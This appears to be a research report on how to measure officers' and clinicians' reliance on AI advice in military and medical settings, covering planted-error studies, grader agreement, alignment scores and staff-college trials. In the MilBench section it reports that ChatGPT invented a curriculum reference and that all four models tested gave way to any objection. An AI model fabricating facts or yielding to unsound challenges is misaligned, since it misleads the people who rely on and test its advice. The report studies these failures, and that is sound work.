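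### Errors in a chatbot's answers

With language models, researchers can plant errors in conversation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered adapted items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, so the mistakes came in its usual fluent prose.

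Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. People who trusted AI more were more prone to it, which is further evidence that reported trust has some connection with behaviour.

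PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes two further experiments. In one, half of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit per puzzle. The other, with 450 participants, tested payment and immediate feedback, which Shaw and Nave expected to make people think harder and overrule the chatbot more often. These changes affected overall performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced accuracy. This weakens the objection that people accept bad advice in experiments only because they have nothing to lose, although a small payment is a poor substitute for the stakes of a military decision.

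The results are strong evidence that a chatbot's errors become its users' errors, but weaker evidence that users surrender their judgment to it. Someone who examines a wrong but well-argued answer and finds it convincing would get the same accuracy score as someone who copies it unread. The difference matters for a headquarters because a rule that officers must read every recommendation would help prevent unread copying, but wouldn't keep them from being persuaded by a wrong answer. Researchers would need records of what people checked to tell the two apart.

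### How many officers and errors a study needs

Planted errors yield little data per person, and military studies often have few participants. Suppose 12 officers see three planted errors each, for 36 observations in total, and catch half of them. If the observations are independent, the standard error of the catch rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 36), or 0.083. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 34 to 66 per cent.

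The observations are unlikely to be independent, because a careful officer tends to catch all three errors and a careless one tends to miss them. If answers from the same officer correlate at 0.3, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, and the margin of error by the square root of 1.6, which brings it to about 21 points. Researchers can use the same formula to estimate what they would gain from other designs.

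| Officers | Planted errors each | Observations | Margin of error at a 50 per cent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 (first failure only) | 12 | 28 points |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 21 points |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 17 points |
| 52 | 3 | 156 | 10 points |

Planting more errors per officer adds little precision and makes the machine look less reliable than it is. Adding officers helps much more, but commanders are reluctant to release 52 planners for a day. Comparing two displays is harder still. With 12 officers on each display and three errors per officer, the catch rates would have to differ by about 29 percentage points to reach significance, so an improvement from 50 to 70 per cent would usually not be significant.

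Even if officers catch all 36 planted errors and the observations are independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 8 per cent. To show that officers miss fewer than 1 in 100, a study would need about 300 catches without a miss.

### Objections to planting errors

Invented errors can differ from real ones. A real identification aid errs most on distant or half-hidden vehicles, which people also find hard. When researchers assign errors at random, as Horowitz and Kahn did, many fall on easy cases, and people catch more of them than they would in real use. But random assignment also makes the cases with right and wrong advice equally hard, so any difference in behaviour is due to the advice. Errors taken from the system's own logs are more realistic but give researchers less of this control. A study can include both kinds and compare how often people catch each. It can also ask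 experts to tell the invented errors from the real ones. If they cannot, the difference probably matters little.

Suspicion is hard to remove from these experiments, because soldiers who test a new machine expect tricks and may check advice that they would accept in everyday work. Researchers can estimate the effect by running some sessions without planted errors and counting how often officers challenge sound advice. They can also hide a few faults in several days of routine work, if the unit can spare the time. If wary officers miss 40 per cent of the errors, busy and trusting ones will probably miss at least as many. A perfect score from wary officers is much weaker evidence of how well officers would catch errors in ordinary use.

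Concealing the errors is a form of deception, and soldiers may find it difficult to refuse a study that their commander supports. Researchers can say beforehand that the system makes mistakes without saying where. This is honest, but it puts people on guard. Soldiers also need assurance that nobody will tell their superiors which errors they missed. In field trials, a safety officer has to know every planted error and be able to step in before it causes harm, since an error could send a convoy onto a weak bridge.

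Planted errors can also leave participants with a false idea of how reliable the program is. Officers who met three bad recommendations in ten may distrust a program that errs once in a hundred, as the students did in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. A debriefing that excuses the faults too readily could leave them trusting it too much. It is better to show them the program's real record and let them practise with its normal output before they use it on duty. Researchers also need to remove the faulty plans from shared files and from any data used to retrain the program, or someone may use the plans by mistake and the program may learn to repeat the errors.

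## Judging reliance when experts disagree about the right answer

Researchers can plant an error in a plan, such as a route over a weak bridge, and count the officers who notice it. But most of a plan's quality depends on decisions that are harder to judge, such as whether to cross the river tonight or wait for more artillery. If two experienced planners give opposite answers, researchers have no ground truth, so they can't score an officer's choices against an answer key.

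### Why many military judgements have no answer key

An enemy reacts to what a brigade does. The northern crossing may be better only while the enemy expects a southern one, so whether it is better depends on a choice the enemy has not yet made.

The staff also never sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. If the brigade crosses in the north and loses 20 vehicles, the staff does not know what the brigade would have lost by crossing in the south. The staff therefore cannot tell whether an officer who overruled the program rejected a better plan.

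Planners can also agree on every forecast and still disagree about what to do, because one would accept 30 casualties to gain a day and another would not. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that information should be neutral about such preferences but that decisions cannot be. An officer may therefore reject a recommendation without finding a factual mistake in it, because it involves more risk than the officer would accept.

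Researchers can sometimes measure these preferences without knowing the right answer. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) did so for emergency triage, in which patients are sorted by urgency. It compared language models' decisions with the models' own probability estimates across 1,248 case variants. If a model estimates a 10 per cent chance of an emergency and still sends the patient for urgent care, it accepts on average nine false alarms to catch one emergency, so it must weight a missed emergency at least nine times as heavily as a false alarm. The implied weights varied substantially between models, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them. The same calculation could show whether an officer's choices fit the officer's own forecasts, but not whether those forecasts were accurate.

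### Why outcomes mislead

The outcome of a plan can't reliably show whether choosing it was right, because a sound decision can end badly. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know beforehand, the northern crossing has an 80 per cent chance of success and the southern one 60 per cent. If 100 staffs choose the north and 100 choose the south, about 20 of the better choices will fail and 60 of the worse ones will succeed. An evaluator who grades the staffs by their results will misgrade about 80 of the 200.

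Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by how good it was when someone made it. *Artificial fairness?* suggests how large this bias may be in a related field, policing. The 642 participants considered a police decision, and the researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm had made it and whether it had succeeded. Participants rated the decision-making a little over half a standard deviation more trustworthy after a success than after a failure. This difference was larger than the one between human and algorithmic decisions. Part of it may be reasonable, since failure is weak evidence of a bad decision when people know little else about the decision.

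This bias could affect a reliance study in two ways. Evaluators who know that the crossing failed may call the officer over-reliant, even though they might have praised the same conduct after a success. If the researchers collect the officer's trust rating after the exercise, it may also partly reflect who won.

### Expert panels

Studies that lack ground truth often have a panel of experienced officers grade each plan, as in Air Force trials that rated plans for viability. The best argument for panels is that experts can weigh things that no available measure captures, such as whether a tired battalion could move as far in one night as the plan requires. They can also grade a plan without knowing its outcome or whether a person or a machine wrote it. But experts disagree, and a single figure for agreement can hide how much.

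Suppose two graders each rate 100 plans produced by a planning program.

| | Grader B: viable | Grader B: not viable |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: viable** | 60 | 13 |
| **Grader A: not viable** | 12 | 15 |

They agree on 75 plans, so raw agreement is 75 per cent. But both call most plans viable, and two people who do that will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

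Grader A calls 73 per cent of the plans viable and grader B 72 per cent. If their ratings were unrelated, they would both say "viable" for 0.73 × 0.72, or 52.6 per cent of plans, and both say "not viable" for 0.27 × 0.28, or 7.6 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore about 60 per cent, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.37. A kappa of 0 would mean that the graders agreed no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 that they always agreed.

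Now suppose an officer reviews the same 100 plans and accepts 80: 57 of the 60 that both graders call viable, 3 of the 15 that both reject, and 20 of the 25 on which they split (10 that only A calls viable and 10 that only B does). The officer's over-reliance rate, the share of bad plans that the officer accepts, depends on who decides which plans are bad.

| A plan counts as bad if | Bad plans | Accepted by the officer | Over-reliance rate |
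|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders reject it | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Grader B rejects it | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Grader A rejects it | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| Either grader rejects it | 40 | 23 | 58% |

The officer's decisions are the same in every row. Grader A calls 13 of grader B's 28 bad plans viable. If researchers use B's ratings as the key and call the officer over-reliant at 46 per cent, they must say the same of grader A, who had no machine to defer to. The 20 per cent figure is the easiest to defend, but it covers only the clearest failures and is based on 15 plans.

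Kappa also has a weakness because it depends on how common each rating is. If the 75 agreements had been on 38 viable plans and 37 bad ones, and the disagreements had split the same way, kappa would have been about 0.50. Studies should therefore publish the full table of ratings as well as kappa.

Adding graders helps when their disagreement comes from each overlooking different things. If 0.37 is treated as the reliability of one grader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.75 for the average of five. But if the graders disagree because some accept more casualties than others, averaging only produces the majority's preference. Graders can also agree on a wrong answer. Those who learned the same doctrine at the same staff college may all reject an unfamiliar plan that would have worked.

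### What the officer could have known

Another approach is to grade the decision against the information available when the officer made it. Researchers save the maps, reports and messages from that moment, and graders who do not know the outcome decide whether accepting the recommendation was reasonable. This is the fairest standard for the officer, who is not blamed for failing to foresee, for example, that the enemy would move its guns to the northern bridge an hour later.

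Deciding what information counts as available to an officer is difficult. An officer who opened only the program's summary did not know that the bridge was weak, but could have found out in two minutes from the engineers' report. Considering only what officers had read rewards those who read nothing, while considering everything on the network expects more than anyone could read in the time. Researchers need to set the limit in advance, for example by counting any report an officer could have opened within ten minutes. Even then, two graders with the same file may weigh the risks differently.

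### Simulated outcomes

Researchers can test the rejected plan in a simulation, which is not possible in a war. They run the northern and southern crossings many times each against a simulated enemy and compare the results, so that one lucky or unlucky run has little effect on the comparison. With 100 runs each and success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, the difference of 20 points has a margin of error of about 12 points.

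More runs reduce that margin but do not correct a wrong assumption in the model. If the simulated enemy never moves its reserves at night, a night crossing will look safe in run after run. The test is also unfair if the planning program's developers tuned the program on the same simulator, because its plans may exploit the simulator's quirks. An officer who sensibly distrusted such a plan would count as under-reliant. Someone also has to decide how many lost vehicles are as bad as an hour's delay before the simulation can rank the plans.

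### Process standards

Researchers can also grade how the officer reached the decision. They record whether the officer checked the program's sources, looked for evidence against its recommendation, and gave reasons that fit the case. A test team can do this for a single decision on the day it happens, even if experts never agree on the best plan. Process records also show partial use of advice. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI for clinicians, points out that users may follow only parts of a recommendation or take inspiration from it, which a count of acceptances and rejections misses.

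The main weakness of a process standard, as with any log of what people check, is that officers can satisfy it without thinking. Officers who file false training certificates could also open every source for three seconds, and may write their reasons after making up their minds. Checking also takes time. Two triage experts interviewed in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* said they left patients to the agent without reading its explanations because reviewing them took too long.

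A better process test would check whether evidence changes the decision. Researchers could give half the officers an engineers' report that supports the recommended crossing and the other half one that undermines it. If both groups accept the plan equally often, the officers' checking has no effect on their decisions, however thorough it looks in the log. For this test, experts need to agree only on whether each report should make a reasonable person more or less likely to accept the plan, not on which plan is best.

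### How In the Moment measures agreement on priorities

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, chose a different substitute for a right answer in its In the Moment programme, which studies whether people will delegate decisions to a machine that shares their priorities. The programme targets what the agency calls difficult domains, where trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists. DARPA (2022) planned 3.5 years of work on battlefield triage, beginning with small units and moving on to mass-casualty events. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents a score for alignment, the match between human and machine priorities, as a way to establish appropriate trust.

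*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the measurement works. A participant answers triage questions that each set one priority against another. For instance, a medic who cares most about the number of lives saved may treat several moderately injured soldiers before one severely wounded soldier, while another medic may do the opposite. The researchers use the answers to build a profile of how strongly and how consistently the participant favours each priority.

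They then compare this profile with the pattern of an AI's choices using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is smallest when the two patterns are identical and largest when they do not overlap. Finally, participants see decisions by anonymous decision-makers, without knowing which are AI systems, and rate how trustworthy each one is and how willing they would be to delegate similar decisions to it.

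The researchers adopted full profiles after an early trial that summarised each person's priority as a single number. In that trial, alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions that the researchers had written to match perfectly. However, a person and an AI with matching profiles can still make different decisions. If a medic and an AI each favour saving the most lives in 80 of 100 cases, their profiles match, but they could disagree in as many as 40 of the 100.

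The programme can check an AI's choices against labels in the dataset that *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced. Each choice has a label such as high or low risk aversion, and an AI set to high risk aversion is correct when it picks the choice with that label. This shows whether the AI follows its setting, but not whether the patient received the right care.

### What the experiments found

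In a dry run with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relation between alignment and trust. They tested two priorities, saving the most lives and preserving patients' later quality of life. They asked only about 12 questions per priority, although their preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50.

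For the next study they added injury-severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer, cut each scenario to six questions, and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected. This time alignment predicted trust and willingness to delegate for saving lives, but not for quality of life. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell which of them mattered. Cohn and colleagues then rescored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger reference group, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for both priorities. They developed the new scoring after seeing the weak result, so it needs to be confirmed with new participants.

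Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, defined alignment more simply, as whether a synthetic decision-maker made the same choice as the participant in a similar case. Among 263 civilians without medical training, a matching choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02). However, the rating statements covered both the decision-maker's trustworthiness and its fit with the participant's own approach, so some of the association may come from participants correctly reporting that the decision-maker chose as they had.

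Smith and colleagues' statistical model does not support their further conclusion that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker. The relevant effects were far from significant, and the estimates suggest that leaving out explanations reduced trust more when participants disagreed.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports a more consistent pattern across two studies. In the first, which used a mass-casualty scenario, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust for six attributes. The second had more realistic medical detail and two types of AI, and alignment again predicted trust and willingness to use the AI.

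The programme's latest results come from 64 military medical staff. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues first measured each participant's priorities, including how far they favour members of their own unit and how far they consider a patient's moral responsibility for the incident. Participants then rated decisions by an AI set to match their priorities, one set to differ from them, and an unadjusted baseline.

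Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched one priority and 0.23 when it matched several, so it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a page by Kitware, one of the contractors that built the AI systems, gives 85 per cent as the second phase's target, up from 60 per cent.

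These two results are compatible. Ratings differ partly because some people rate more generously than others, which weakens the correlation. In a direct choice, the same person compares both systems, and someone who likes one only slightly better will still choose it every time. The 85 per cent figure therefore measures how often medics preferred the aligned AI, not how much more they trusted it. It also does not show that they would delegate to a machine at all, because both options were machines.

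The United Kingdom ran related trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, described them in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026). Medics reviewed the responses of a simulated lead medic who either shared their priorities or did not, and decided whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Hiding this keeps general opinions of AI out of the results, but medics in service will know when they are delegating to an AI. Dstl has not announced the findings.

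### Appropriate trust or only similarity

There is a good case for counting a preference for a like-minded machine as appropriate trust. Trust concerns whether a system will help achieve its user's goals, and a system that shares the user's priorities is more likely to do so. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiments also had to work out which decision-maker resembled them from the decisions alone. To the extent that their ratings followed alignment, they were telling systems apart rather than accepting everything.

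*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends not only on shared priorities but also on how accurate the agent's beliefs are and which actions it can take. Suppose one AI shares all of a medic's priorities but makes the wrong choice by the medic's own standards in 20 out of 100 cases because it misreads the wounds. Another reads every wound correctly but has different priorities that change its choice in 10 cases. The medic should delegate to the second AI, which makes the choice the medic would want in 90 cases rather than 80. The experiments varied priorities, and their results do not show whether medics would notice that the AI that shared their priorities was less competent.

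The medic's own priorities may also be wrong. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised AI could amplify individual biases, for example by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority, and they want doctrine to limit the personalisation. The First Geneva Convention already sets a standard for some of these choices by allowing only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who treats a lightly wounded member of their own unit before a dying stranger has made a mistake, and so has an AI that does the same, but the programme's measure would count that medic's trust in that AI as a success.

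Similarity also makes over-reliance harder to observe. An AI that copies a medic's priorities will disagree with the medic less often, so more of their errors will be shared, and a switch rate does not count shared errors.

A stronger experiment would vary the AI's priorities and accuracy separately. Each medic would see four systems, one for each combination of shared or different priorities and high or low accuracy. The inaccurate systems would make errors that every expert on a panel recognises, such as missing a collapsed lung. If medics delegated to the system that shared their priorities just as readily when it made these errors, their preference would reflect similarity. If they moved to the accurate system despite its different priorities, they would be distinguishing accurate systems from inaccurate ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

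## Measuring reliance on plans and orders drafted by language models

An officer who receives a ten-page order from a language model rarely accepts or rejects it whole. They may keep the timetable, rewrite the paragraph on artillery, delete an annex, and take from the rest only the idea of crossing at night. Recording the order as "accepted" or "rejected" would hide which parts the officer used. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in research writing, where answers are open-ended and have no ground truth. Researchers therefore need to measure reliance on separate parts of a document.

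### Counting the words that survive

The simplest measure is the share of the model's wording that reaches the final version. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. They split each final text into overlapping sequences of words and counted those that first appeared in the AI's output, leaving out any the user had already typed into the prompt.

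Most people kept either a great deal of the AI's text or very little, so an average would describe few of them. People who wrote pitches with AI also kept more of its text when the researchers offered a bonus for quality (median share 0.87) than when the bonus was for originality (0.67). A staff whose commander wants the order in an hour might likewise keep more text than one whose commander wants a fresh idea, even if both trust the model equally.

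Standard wording inflates the share of matching text, and military orders are full of fixed headings and doctrinal phrases. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) examined a form that a professional had completed from a machine's draft, and found that 26 per cent of the ten-word sequences in the completed form were already in the blank one. With those sequences excluded, 20.5 per cent of the professional's text matched the machine's, but only 7.9 per cent of the machine's text survived in the completed form. The figures differ because the machine wrote much more than the professional submitted, so a study has to state which document each percentage refers to.

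Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. Martin-Boyle and colleagues convert it into a reliance score:

Reliance = 1 − edit distance ÷ number of words in the longer version

A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. Before calculating the score, the researchers remove common words such as "the" and reduce the others to their base forms.

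They used this score in an experiment with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who edited drafts of about 300 words. Participants edited one draft with ordinary links to sources and the other with PaperTrail, an interface that breaks a model's answers into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the source papers. Average trust was lower with PaperTrail (3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but reliance was almost the same (0.75 against 0.73). More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time. One participant questioned the chatbot to verify its answers but edited nothing, and so was scored as fully reliant.

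Edits can also lower the score without changing the substance. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often turned paragraphs in AI drafts into bullet lists and moved information between sections. A staff officer who moves the supply plan into an annex is making the same kind of edit.

### A rewritten order with the same mistake

Suppose a model drafts this paragraph of an order: "The battalion will cross the northern bridge at 0200. Tanks will lead because the structure can support their full weight." The engineers' report, which the staff has on file, lists a limit of 40 tonnes for the northern bridge. The tanks weigh more than 60 tonnes, which the southern bridge would hold.

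A major dislikes the style and rewrites the draft as "Beginning two hours after midnight, North Bridge carries our tanks across first, followed by infantry on foot in three waves." A captain only replaces "northern" with "southern" in the original draft. All three versions are 20 words long, and the counts in the table include every word.

| Measure | The major's version | The captain's version |
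|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Reliance score from edit distance | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Three-word sequences kept | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Ten-word sequences kept | 0 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Tanks sent over a bridge too weak for them | Yes | No |

The major changed 90 per cent of the words but kept the flawed assumption that the bridge could support the tanks. The rewriting also made the assumption harder to find, because the major's version still depends on it but no longer states it. Only the captain corrected the assumption, despite relying on the model far more by every count of words.

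The table also shows that changing one word breaks more than half of the captain's ten-word sequences but only a sixth of the three-word ones. For this reason, Jo and Raghavan used ten-word sequences for stories and three-word sequences for the much shorter pitches.

### Comparing meanings and tracing claims

Semantic similarity is meant to capture ideas that stay the same when the wording changes. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers calculate how closely two lists point in the same direction. Jo and Raghavan found that this can reveal influence that word counts miss. By the end of the story experiment, people who had used AI used wording about as varied as that of people who had not, but their stories were still more alike on most of the embedding measures.

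Embeddings mix subject, meaning and style, and there is no standard one, so Jo and Raghavan chose seven in advance. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) uses an embedding that focuses on style, which can help show whether an edited text resembles its author's writing but not whether its content is sound. In the bridge example, an embedding would probably place the captain's version very close to the draft, since both describe the same battalion crossing the same river at the same hour, and the high similarity score would hide the captain's correction.

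The same problem arose in a study of experts. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) had 13 climate scientists turn an AI draft into a report on the stability of a system of Atlantic currents. The researchers then matched sentences in the two texts by theme. The scientists had kept nearly all the draft's themes, since 123 of its 131 sentences (93.9 per cent) had a counterpart in the final report. They still wrote most of the report, as 58.3 per cent of its 288 sentences had no counterpart in the draft.

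The scientists' two most consequential corrections changed little text. One contradicted the draft's statement that there was "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening, and the other lowered the stated confidence that humans had caused the weakening from medium to low. A sentence on the same theme counts as retained even if its meaning was reversed, so the 93.9 per cent figure does not measure how much of the draft the scientists believed. The scientists were also co-authors of the study, and no group wrote a report without AI for comparison.

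Tracing each claim comes closer to what a commander needs to know. Researchers list every claim in the draft, then record whether it was true and whether the final version keeps, corrects or drops it. For the major's order, the entry would read "northern bridge can carry tanks: false, kept". Software can do part of this work. PaperTrail's extraction step found 88 per cent of the claims that human annotators had marked in one collection of scientific texts, and 62 per cent of those that a language model had listed in another. Missing 12 per cent of claims might be acceptable when calculating an average, but a missed claim could be as important as the one about the bridge. Trained coders also have to add unstated assumptions, and different coders may add different ones.

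### Known errors and records of checking

Researchers can avoid listing every claim by planting a few errors and following only those. They should check whether each error was corrected instead of how much the draft was edited, as a simulation with 20 primary care doctors shows. The doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that at least 13 of the 20 missed each error, so some doctors edited a faulty draft without correcting its error.

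If 35 to 45 per cent of the drafts were sent unedited, then seven to nine doctors sent each draft as it was, so at least four others must have edited it and left the error in. Researchers who relied only on a log of edits would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

These results may not match ordinary practice, because the simulation gave every doctor a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from the records of 75 health professionals in New York that they used the AI's drafts only 19.4 per cent of the time. People who can ignore a draft may use it mainly when it looks good. This could make them safer than the doctors in the simulation, or it could mean that the errors in the drafts they use are the hardest to see.

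Researchers can also count the sources people open and time how long they spend checking, but neither figure is easy to interpret. The NASA participants clicked on source features 12.5 times on average with PaperTrail and 8.3 times with ordinary links, a difference that was not significant. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that extra clicks could mean closer checking, confusion, or an interface that needs more clicks to do the same thing. The order of the clicks would help to distinguish these, since an officer who opens the engineers' report and then changes the bridge in the plan has probably used the report.

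Time spent is also an ambiguous measure of reliance. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. They might have been checking the drafts or simply had more to read. Buck and colleagues recorded 46 hours and 33 minutes of work, but their software stopped timing only after 15 minutes of inactivity and could not detect proofreading on paper.

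### Options that nobody considered

A draft can also influence a staff through what it leaves out. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) mentions a war game at the college in which an AI system never prompted planners to consider Taiwan, a critical variable, because the scenario data did not include it. No measure based on the draft's text can detect this influence, because if the model never suggests a feint, for example, and the staff never thinks of one, there is no sentence about it to keep or delete.

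Asking participants whether a draft narrowed their thinking doesn't solve this, because they can report that it did only if they have some idea of what they would have thought without it. When Buck and colleagues surveyed their scientists, 31 per cent agreed that the AI draft had anchored their thinking, 23 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral.

Researchers can estimate how much a model narrows the range of plans by comparing groups of staffs. Suppose ten staffs working without AI consider six different courses of action between them, while ten staffs using the same model consider three. Each AI-assisted staff might have produced a good plan, so only the comparison would show that half the options had disappeared. Jo and Raghavan's results suggest that this concern is realistic. Texts written with AI were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 embedding tests, even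 after people had edited them. An enemy facing several brigades that use one model could benefit from the similarity of their plans.

### What the staff-college trials measured

The most direct military evidence comes from officers in training at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which tested AI in mission analysis. In this step, a staff works out its task, the enemy's situation and its own constraints before developing courses of action. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes how 14 students prepared a briefing by standard methods while two others built AI agents to produce the same briefing. The 14 took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents.

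The pair used AI and the staff of 14 did not, so the trial can't show whether AI or team size saved the time. Two people have less to coordinate than 14 and might have finished early without AI, though probably with a less thorough product. Separating these effects would take at least two more teams, a pair without AI and a staff of 14 with it. Even then, with one team per condition, the result would depend heavily on who was in each team. The reported times also include half an hour of rehearsal for the large staff and none for the pair.

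The article rates the AI-assisted briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent when the slides that depended on maps and diagrams are excluded. A score of 100 per cent means an exact match, so a better answer than the human staff's would lower the score. The article calls the AI's mission statement clearer than the staff's. It does not identify who assigned the ratings or say whether they knew which team had produced which briefing. The AI's products also lacked risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. The trial measured only speed and quality, not whether the pair noticed the missing assessments before they finished, which would have been evidence about reliance.

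The college's wargaming trial, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, came closer to observing reliance. A model decided the result of each turn as a staff tested two courses of action. In one turn, three friendly companies attacked a defending force of more than five. The model put friendly strength after the attack at 75 per cent and enemy strength at 40 per cent, which the staff thought too optimistic. The model's reply attributed the result to the full effect of aircraft and artillery. When the staff reran the turn, friendly strength fell to 70 per cent with weaker air support, 65 per cent with weaker artillery and 55 per cent with both.

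These reruns show that the model responded consistently to its inputs, though the article concludes that they proved its logic sound. The staff checked the model against itself, and a model that overestimated air power would have produced the same pattern. The episode was a recorded change of mind after an initial disagreement, which is what a switch rate counts, but without an independent answer nobody could tell whether the change was right. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure reliance.

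The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. Using surveys and the vendor's usage records, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used the model most in mission analysis and when working outside their specialty. An artillery officer, for example, was more eager to consult it when playing a logistics planner. Chapa and Cantu give no usage figures. In the last exercise, staffs were larger and more students worked in their own fields, so expertise, group size and experience with the tool all changed at once.

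Chapa and Cantu's data show how often students consulted the model, which reveals something about delegation, but not what students did with its answers. The pattern still matters for research on reliance, because officers who consult a model mainly about unfamiliar subjects are using it where they are least able to recognise its mistakes. Chapa and Cantu recommend checkpoints at which teams must use AI. That may be good practice, but it would make usage rates useless as a sign of trust.

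A German experiment has the strongest design of the four. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers 30 minutes to analyse 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. They randomly assigned 14 of the soldiers to work with AI search, summaries and automatic labelling of names and places. They scored the soldiers' answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average. The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points and the others 11.5 (p = .007). The advantage was clear on factual questions but not significant on those that required an argument.

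The experiment measured quality within a fixed time, not reliance, but it could also have measured reliance. It included two trap questions, and the AI search answered both wrongly. One asked which other nations had taken part in an American air strike, when none had. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied the wrong answers. The AI group scored higher than the control group on every item but one, so the wrong answers can have lowered its score below the control group's on at most one of the two trap questions. Comparing each soldier's answers with the search output would have shown who followed the bad advice.

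### What MilBench grades

In the MilBench pilot at the Army War College, which educates senior officers, Boyce and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that students take after their core courses. Eight faculty members on three panels asked questions from the official list, followed up with their own, and graded the answers using a rubric that described what each grade required.

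The rubric has three equally weighted categories: integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. For integration, a B requires combining material from at least two courses, perhaps after prompting, and a B+ or A− requires at least three. Examiners graded independently before discussing the result. Boyce and colleagues then converted the letter grades to numbers (A = 4.00, A− = 3.67, B+ = 3.33) and averaged them across the three categories. Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38 each, and Gemini 3.28.

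Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the test treated each category grade as a separate observation. Grades that one examiner gives to one performance tend to rise and fall together, so the p-value (below .001) makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All eight examiners also knew they were grading AI. One gave grades that averaged in the A range but later rated the same systems as below average or failing in a survey. Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts.

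The pilot had no users, so even perfect grading would not measure how people use the models. A model's grade would be the same whether or not an officer using it noticed its errors. The rubric also has no separate category for factual accuracy. ChatGPT averaged a B+ even though it described an outdated Pentagon procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. A user would have to catch errors like these in an otherwise good answer.

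The examiners also noticed that all four models gave way when challenged instead of defending a position. If a model agrees with sound and unsound objections alike, an officer who tests its recommendation by objecting can't tell from its agreement whether the objection was right, and may abandon good advice.

### A minimum design

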